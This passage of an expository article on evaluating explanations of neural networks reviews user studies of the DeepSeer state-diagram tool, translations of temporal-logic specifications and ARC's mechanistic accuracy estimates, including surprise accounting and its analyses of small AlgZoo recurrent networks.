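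Both experiments used specifications of robot movement, not explanations of neural networks. Participants also had to work out the geometry of a game, which may be harder than reasoning about strings of letters. Even so, these studies are much closer to how people use explanations than a count of subformulas is.

### A state diagram tested with programmers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of recurrent networks with people using *DeepSeer*, an interactive tool that displays a text classifier as a state diagram. DeepSeer builds on DeepStellar's partition of the hidden space, but groups the vectors with a Gaussian mixture model instead of a grid. This keeps the number of states manageable and assigns every new vector to one of them.

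In the diagram, a state's colour shows the label it usually leads to, and its size reflects how many texts pass through it. Clicking on a state shows the words and phrases that most often lead to it. DeepSeer also lists phrases that often change the network's prediction, and sequences of states that occur only in misclassified training texts. For a single text, it applies the network's output layer after every word, so the user can see where the prediction changes.

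To check the diagrams' faithfulness, the researchers measured how often the abstracted model and the network made the same prediction on test data. The two agreed 99% of the time for a network that detects toxic comments, 97% for one that detects insincere questions on the website Quora, and 85% for one that sorts news articles into four topics. The 99% is weaker evidence of faithfulness because 92% of the training comments for that network belonged to one class. The 85% is low for a debugging tool, because the diagram disagreed with the news network on more test articles (15%) than the network misclassified (about 12%).

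The user study compared DeepSeer with LIME, a popular tool that explains one prediction at a time. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour on similar inputs and scores each word's importance. The 28 participants were graduate students with some experience of machine learning. Half used DeepSeer and half LIME, and each person worked with either the Quora network or the news network. Both networks were GRUs with 256 hidden units, and their diagrams had 40 states.

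After a short tutorial, participants explored the network for 30 minutes and wrote down what they had learned about its behaviour, its faults and how to improve it. They then had 10 minutes to explain five misclassifications.

| Result | DeepSeer | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| Correct insights about the network, whole group | 53 | 21 |
| Reasonable explanations of the five errors, per person | 4.3 | 1.9 |
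| Words correctly blamed for an error, per person | 4.9 | 2.1 |
| Words wrongly blamed, per person | 0.9 | 3.5 |

These differences were all statistically significant, and both groups took about the same time. One DeepSeer user noticed that "football" had put the network in a state for sport, but "UK" then moved it to a state for world news, where it stayed. Nobody in the LIME group described an error in this way. However, DeepSeer's users rated their tasks as more mentally demanding, with a median of 5 out of 7 compared with 4 for LIME. Four of the 14 users found the diagram at least slightly overwhelming.

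It is hard to tell how much the state diagram contributed, because DeepSeer's users also had the lists of phrases and the predictions after each word, which LIME's users did not. All 14 DeepSeer users found the word-by-word predictions useful, and 11 found the diagram useful. The predictions come straight from the network's output layer and require no states. Testing DeepSeer without the diagram would have separated the diagram's effect from that of the other features, and Wang and colleagues suggest removing features in this way in future work.

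LIME was also a weak comparison for questions about overall behaviour, since it explains only single predictions. The researchers tried two older tools designed for recurrent networks but could not get them to run. They compared participants' explanations of the errors with their own, which they had based partly on the network's hidden states. This may have favoured participants who could see those states. They chose 40 states as a compromise between accuracy and effort, and did not test whether people did better with 20 or 80.

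A readable diagram can also make a weak explanation convincing. In the paper's example of how a developer might use the tool, the network for toxic comments correctly reacts to an insult but changes its prediction to "positive" at the word "quarters". The developer finds that 27 of the 28 training comments containing this word are labelled "positive" and concludes that the network has learned a false association. But 92% of all training comments are labelled "positive", so any neutral word found in 28 comments would have about 26 with that label. The diagram correctly shows where the prediction changes, but the label counts are weak evidence of why it changes. Asking participants to predict the network's output on new texts would have tested their understanding more strictly.

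### Machine checkers and translations into words

Some explanations may not need human readers. Khmelnitsky and colleagues pass extracted automata to a model checker, which can easily search an automaton too large for a person to read. A program could also decide exactly whether every plan in the capture-the-flag game wins, because the game's rules are precise.

A model checker spares people from reading a long explanation, but someone still has to write the right requirement as a short formula. Hurley and colleagues chose the game as a simple stand-in for goals that are harder to formalise, such as watching out for nearby cyclists. They cite the safety researcher Nancy Leveson's observation that almost all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements, not from errors in implementing them. Greenman and colleagues found the most errors when people wrote requirements, 28% even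 among researchers.

Another option is to translate the formulas into words, but the experiment by Siu and colleagues gives little support for doing so word for word. Participants preferred the English text to the formulas but were not significantly more accurate with it, so unfamiliar symbols were evidently not the main difficulty. People reading the text still had to work out which plans the specification allowed.

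A language model could write a freer paraphrase, such as "after every a, the next symbol other than c is b". None of these experiments tested such paraphrases, so they provide no evidence that language models produce them reliably or that people understand them better. Readers might also miss a mistake in a fluent sentence. A program could check for mistakes by comparing the original formula with a translation of the sentence back into LTL. This would catch many errors, but English can be ambiguous in the same places where people misread LTL. "The light stays red until it turns green" may or may not mean that the light will eventually turn green, and translating into English and back could miss that difference.

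Examples can make such differences visible. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that generates a signal satisfying a given formula so that users can compare it with what they meant. The researchers found it useful for their own formulas, despite their background in logic, but this was not a controlled test. A similar tool could show that LEXR's formula accepts acb, so readers would not have to think of that string themselves, the step that many participants in the capture-the-flag experiments got wrong.

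## Explanations judged by how well they predict accuracy

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, judges explanations without using human readers. In *AlgZoo*, a collection of small trained networks published with an analysis in January 2026, ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the quantity that training minimises. A mechanistic estimate is derived from the network's weights, not from its results on a sample of inputs. In practice, ARC mostly estimates accuracy, which is closely related to loss.

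### Deduction and sampling

If a network has to pick one of ten numbers, one can estimate its accuracy at 10% before looking at any weights. This is a very crude mechanistic estimate, and a better one needs facts about how the network works.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) contrasts mechanistic estimation with sampling, using the example of a network with 2ⁿ possible inputs. A rough initial argument suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on each of a hundred tested inputs. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because nobody has yet found a reason in the network's structure to expect an output of 1 on the other inputs.

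ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), by one of its researchers, gives the working rule as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, whether in the whole network or in its parts. LEXR's statistical guarantee does not meet this rule because it relies on sampling, while checking all 12 updates of the two-unit network for G(a → X b) does, because the result is deduced.

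A mechanistic estimate can rest on unproved assumptions. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal, Lawrence Chan and others proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. Checking every input gave the tightest bound but the longest proof, and shorter proofs gave looser bounds. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes this trade-off to the fact that a proof must allow for the worst possible interaction between any two parts of a network, even an incidental one. ARC instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. People reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be 0, which nobody has proved. Such an estimate can be wrong, and it changes when someone points out more structure.

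### Error for a given amount of computation

ARC's more practical measure is the squared difference between the estimate and the true accuracy, for a given amount of computation. The baseline is random sampling, which has an expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N when a network with true accuracy p is run on N random inputs. For a network that is 95.3% accurate, a thousand runs give a typical error of 0.7 percentage points, and ten thousand runs give 0.2. A mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as a thousand runs should therefore be within about 0.7 points of the true accuracy. Any single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks, produced either by training with different random seeds or, with less computation, by adding noise to one network's weights.

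ARC conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, given the right advice about the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle. The advice is the explanation, and its length must be at most proportional to the number of weights.

The first version of the principle in *Competing with sampling* has a loophole, since the advice could simply be the network's accuracy. The revised version splits the input into two parts, c and x. The estimator must predict the network's average accuracy over x for a randomly chosen c, and a short piece of advice cannot contain the answers for every c. For a network that reads ten numbers, for example, c could be the first three, and the estimator would have to predict the network's average accuracy over all ways of continuing the sequence.

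### Surprise accounting

The stricter yardstick is surprise accounting, which Jacob Hilton introduced in ARC's 2024 post. It measures how surprising a fact remains once someone has explained it:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

Both terms are in bits. An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a fair coin flip carries one bit. The first term counts how often the explanation relied on something that happened to be true, and the second counts what it leaves to chance.

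Hilton's example is an eight-input circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The inputs feed a top half and a bottom half, and a final gate combines the two. The circuit looks random, but it outputs "true" for all 256 combinations of inputs.

| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
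| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs "true" for three quarters of random inputs, so after the first observation each of the 256 outputs carries only log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves tend to disagree, which raises the probability of "true" to about 0.78. Describing this pattern takes 15 bits and saves barely more than that. The last observation takes 7 more bits and makes every output certain, because the bottom half is exactly the negation of the top half, and "A or not A" is always true.

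To tell whether a better explanation might exist, ARC compares an explanation's total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the fact. Hilton had built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and copying its negation, so he knew that, barring a coincidence, there was no further pattern to find. For a trained network, ARC compares the total with the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the weights. It calls an explanation a full understanding if the total is no higher than this number. A lookup table can qualify if the network has only memorised its answers and no other explanation has a lower total.

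### A network with ten parameters

The networks in AlgZoo include transformers and recurrent networks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC has spent most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. Their inputs are real numbers from a standard normal distribution. They start with a hidden state of 0 and apply the rule

h' = ReLU(W_hh h + W_hi x)

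to each number x. After the last number, a third matrix turns the hidden state into one score per position, and the highest score is the answer.

The smallest network in ARC's analysis has two hidden units and reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so it only has to pick the smaller one. It makes about one error in 13,000. ARC rescales the hidden units so that their input weights are 1 and −1, which does not change the network's output. If the rows of W_hh were then (−1, 1) and (1, −1), the final values of the units would be ReLU(x₁ − x₀) and ReLU(x₀ − x₁). With readout weights of 1 and −1, the first position would score x₁ − x₀ and the second x₀ − x₁, so the network would always be right.

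The trained network only approximates this design. Let the rows of W_hh be (−a, b) and (c, −d). ARC found that a and d are positive and at most 1, while b and c are at least 1. Let Δ be the second position's score minus the first's. The answer is correct if Δ is positive when x₀ is larger and negative when x₁ is larger. Each unit affects Δ through the readout, the first with a weight of −P and the second with a weight of Q, where P and Q are positive. This gives six linear pieces:

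| x₀ | x₁ | Units active at the end | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | below ax₀ | second | Q(cx₀ − x₁) |
| positive | between ax₀ and cx₀ | both | (Pa + Qc)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| positive | above cx₀ | first | P(ax₀ − x₁) |
| negative | below bx₀ | second | Q(dx₀ − x₁) |
| negative | between bx₀ and dx₀ | both | (Pb + Qd)x₀ − (P + Q)x₁ |
| negative | above dx₀ | first | P(bx₀ − x₁) |

In the four pieces with one active unit, Δ always has the correct sign. The other two pieces contain the line x₀ = x₁, where the network is always right only if the coefficients of x₀ and x₁ are equal. They agree only to within about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so the network's decision boundary is tilted slightly away from that line.

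The error rate follows from the tilt. At 45 degrees, a slope that is off by 1/2,048 changes the angle by half as much, 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two pieces together give wrong answers over 1/2,048 of a radian. Multiplying both inputs by the same positive number doesn't change the answer, and every direction is equally likely under the normal distribution. The error rate is therefore about 1/(2π × 2,048), or one in 13,000, which closely matches the measured rate.

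This estimate takes only a handful of operations, and ARC notes that sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to match it. However, sampling is easy to beat when errors are rare. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that guessing zero for the probability of a very rare event already has a tiny squared error. Someone who assumed without analysis that this network was always right would be off by one in 13,000, about as close as 13,000 samples would typically get. Adding noise to the weights would show the weakness of this guess, because it would stay at 100% while the accuracy of the noisy networks varied.

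For surprise accounting, ARC counts 14 bits for the signs of the ten parameters and for whether each of the four entries of W_hh is above or below 1 in size. It adds 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four pieces with one active unit, and 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each. The calculation leaves almost nothing unexplained, so the total is about 40 bits. ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the optimisation in training, which probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. It is fairly comfortable calling the result a full understanding.

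The count involves some judgement. In the four pieces with one active unit, the ratio of the two coefficients is c, a, d or b, so the 4-bit comparison follows from sizes that ARC had already checked. ARC does not count steps that follow by deduction, so the total could be 36 bits. The 4-bit difference hardly matters, but the number to compare the total with is also uncertain, because nobody measured how many bits of optimisation training used. The ten 32-bit weights give only an upper limit of 320 bits.

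### Symmetry in a network with 32 parameters

The next network has four hidden units, reads three numbers and is 98.5% accurate. Each additional number multiplies the possible patterns of active units, so the number of linear pieces can grow exponentially with sequence length. Checking the pieces one by one would soon require more bits than the weights contain and more computation than sampling. ARC considered a purely piece-by-piece explanation inadequate even for this network, and used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks.

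Suppose that a = d, b = c and P = Q in the smaller network. Changing the signs of both inputs then swaps the roles of the two hidden units and changes the sign of Δ. Because of this symmetry, the three pieces with negative x₀ mirror the three with positive x₀, so checking three pieces is enough. Describing the symmetry takes some bits, but it saves more in a network with many pieces. If the symmetry is only approximate, using it reduces the work but makes the estimate less accurate.

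ARC produced two estimates for the 32-parameter network, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, but is less certain of this than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a hand-built network that performs the same task with 99.99% accuracy, so the researchers evidently understood what the trained network was approximating.

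### Running maxima in a network with 432 parameters

The largest network that ARC analysed in detail has 16 hidden units, reads ten numbers and is 95.3% accurate. At 32 bits each, its weights contain 13,824 bits, so an explanation that used one bit for each linear piece would exceed this limit if there were more than 13,824 pieces. ARC instead looked for hidden units with a recognisable function.

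Units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. After rescaling, their updates are approximately

u₂' = ReLU(u₂ + u₄) and u₄' = ReLU(x − u₂ − u₄).

Let s be the sum u₂ + u₄, which is never negative. The new value of unit 2 is then s, and the new value of unit 4 is ReLU(x − s), which equals max(x, s) − s. Their sum is max(x, s), so s is always the largest number so far, or 0 if every number has been negative. Unit 2 holds the maximum before the latest number, and unit 4 holds the amount by which that number raised it.

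Three more units build on these two:

u₇' = ReLU(u₂ + u₄ − x)
u₆' = ReLU(u₂ − x)
u₁' = ReLU(u₂ + u₄ + u₆ − u₇ − x)

Unit 7 contains the running maximum minus the latest number. Unit 6 is similar, but its maximum leaves out the number before the latest, because the old value of unit 2 does not yet include it. Unit 1 leaves out the number before that, because its update starts from the running maximum u₂ + u₄ and adds u₆ − u₇, which replaces this maximum with the one unit 6 used one step earlier.

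| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 7 | Unit 6 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

After the last number in this example, unit 1 leaves out 1.2. The maximum of the others is 0.9, which is also the latest number, so unit 1 is 0. Leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the new maximum is then the second-largest number. A full set of these "leave-one-out" maxima would therefore give the position of the largest number and the value of the second-largest. This fails if fewer than two of the ten numbers are positive, since the maxima never go below 0, but only about 1.1% of sequences (11 of 1,024) are like this.

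ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. It needs 22 hidden units, so the trained network, which has 16, cannot be using exactly this design. ARC has not matched most of the trained network's units to units in the hand-built one. The equations for five of the trained units are approximate, and the errors grow as one unit builds on another. Most of the other 11 units have many strong connections, which makes them harder to separate.

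ARC calls its understanding incomplete mainly because it has not led to an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. The leave-one-out maxima help explain how the network could find the right answer, but not why it is right 95.3% of the time rather than 90% or 99%. ARC therefore posed a public challenge to find a method that estimates this network's accuracy mechanistically and performs as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

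### Attempts by readers

Two readers described their progress in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One studied units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that the total each receives from the previous hidden state is approximately

a(δ)·M + b(δ)·max(S, 0),

where M is the largest number so far, S is the second-largest, and δ is how long ago the largest occurred. Each unit has its own coefficients a and b, which vary with δ. The formula explained 99.2% of the variation (R² = 0.992), although only about 95% for some subsets of the data.

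For three of the four units, this form follows from ARC's equations. Unit 6, for example, receives u₂, the maximum of all the numbers except the latest. This maximum is M if the largest number came earlier and max(S, 0) if the largest number was the latest. The fit thus supports ARC's account and extends it to unit 8. ARC replied "Good start!" to the reader, who admitted to understanding only partly how the weights produce this behaviour and had not examined most of the other units or how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

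The other reader, Martin Keane, found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced accuracy, so an explanation cannot ignore the units that are hard to describe. When he set all inputs except the two largest to 0, accuracy rose to 100%. In this simplified case, he described the hidden state as following a spiral over time, which the readout uses to recover the position. A smaller offset, about a quarter of the size, depends on which of the two numbers came first.

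ARC asked whether Keane could turn this into an estimate of accuracy, and noted that he would have to deduce the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out which ReLUs are active after each of the two large inputs. With that pattern fixed, the rest of the computation is linear, so he could combine the steps into one matrix for each pair of positions. But he did not give an accuracy estimate. His simplification, which sets the other eight numbers to 0, also removes the errors that such an estimate has to predict. If the network is always right in that case, those eight numbers must cause its errors on ordinary sequences.

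Nobody appears to have published a solution to the challenge as of October 2026. ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. It reports an algorithm that estimates the average output of random feedforward networks more efficiently than sampling, and has since launched a contest with AIcrowd to improve on its methods. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (2026) applies related methods to random logical formulas and other mathematical problems. ARC expects random recurrent networks to be much harder, because they reuse the same weights at every step and interesting structure can arise in them by chance. For networks with learned structure, *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example.

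### What an estimate of accuracy leaves open

ARC's standard makes explanations easier to compare, because a squared error is less open to dispute than the shape of a plot or the readability of a formula. It also applies to real-valued inputs and continuous hidden states, which MIPS often could not turn into a program. Under this standard, an explanation must also account for a network's mistakes. The explanation "it counts the a's and b's" implies perfect accuracy for the LSTM that failed on aⁿbⁿ above n = 256, so an accurate estimate would also have to include the counter's slightly unequal steps.

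However, an explanation can predict the average correctly and still be wrong about individual inputs. Two networks with an accuracy of 95.3% may fail on completely different sequences. Requiring estimates for many values of c helps, because the explanation must then be right about many smaller groups of inputs. But the requirement still averages over those groups, so a few bad predictions may hardly affect the result. ARC would like to detect when a network gives a good answer on a particular input for the wrong reasons. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has turned this hope into a precise conjecture.

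The estimate also depends on the distribution of inputs. The ten-parameter network makes one error in 13,000 on normally distributed numbers. If both numbers came uniformly from the range 100 to 101, they would usually be much closer in proportion, and the same tilt in the decision boundary would cause errors on about 5% of pairs. The analysis of the linear pieces would still be valid and could be used to calculate the new rate. This calculation is harder for inputs such as chatbot users' messages, whose distribution nobody can write down. *A Mike's-Eye View* suggests learning the distribution from samples while still analysing the network mechanistically, but adds that ARC has spent little time on this problem.

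Finally, the explanation may be unreadable. The analysis of the AlgZoo networks looks like ordinary interpretability research, but ARC regards it mainly as preparation for algorithms that produce estimates automatically. According to *Competing with sampling*, the explanation of a large network will probably be in a formal language, and it might be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. A summary of Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* suggests that the matching sampling principle could provide a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. *AlgZoo* more cautiously describes ARC's broader approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", but perhaps not as "interpretability". People would not need to read the explanation for ARC's intended use, in which an algorithm would use it to estimate how often a network behaves catastrophically, and developers would then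 train the network to reduce that estimate.
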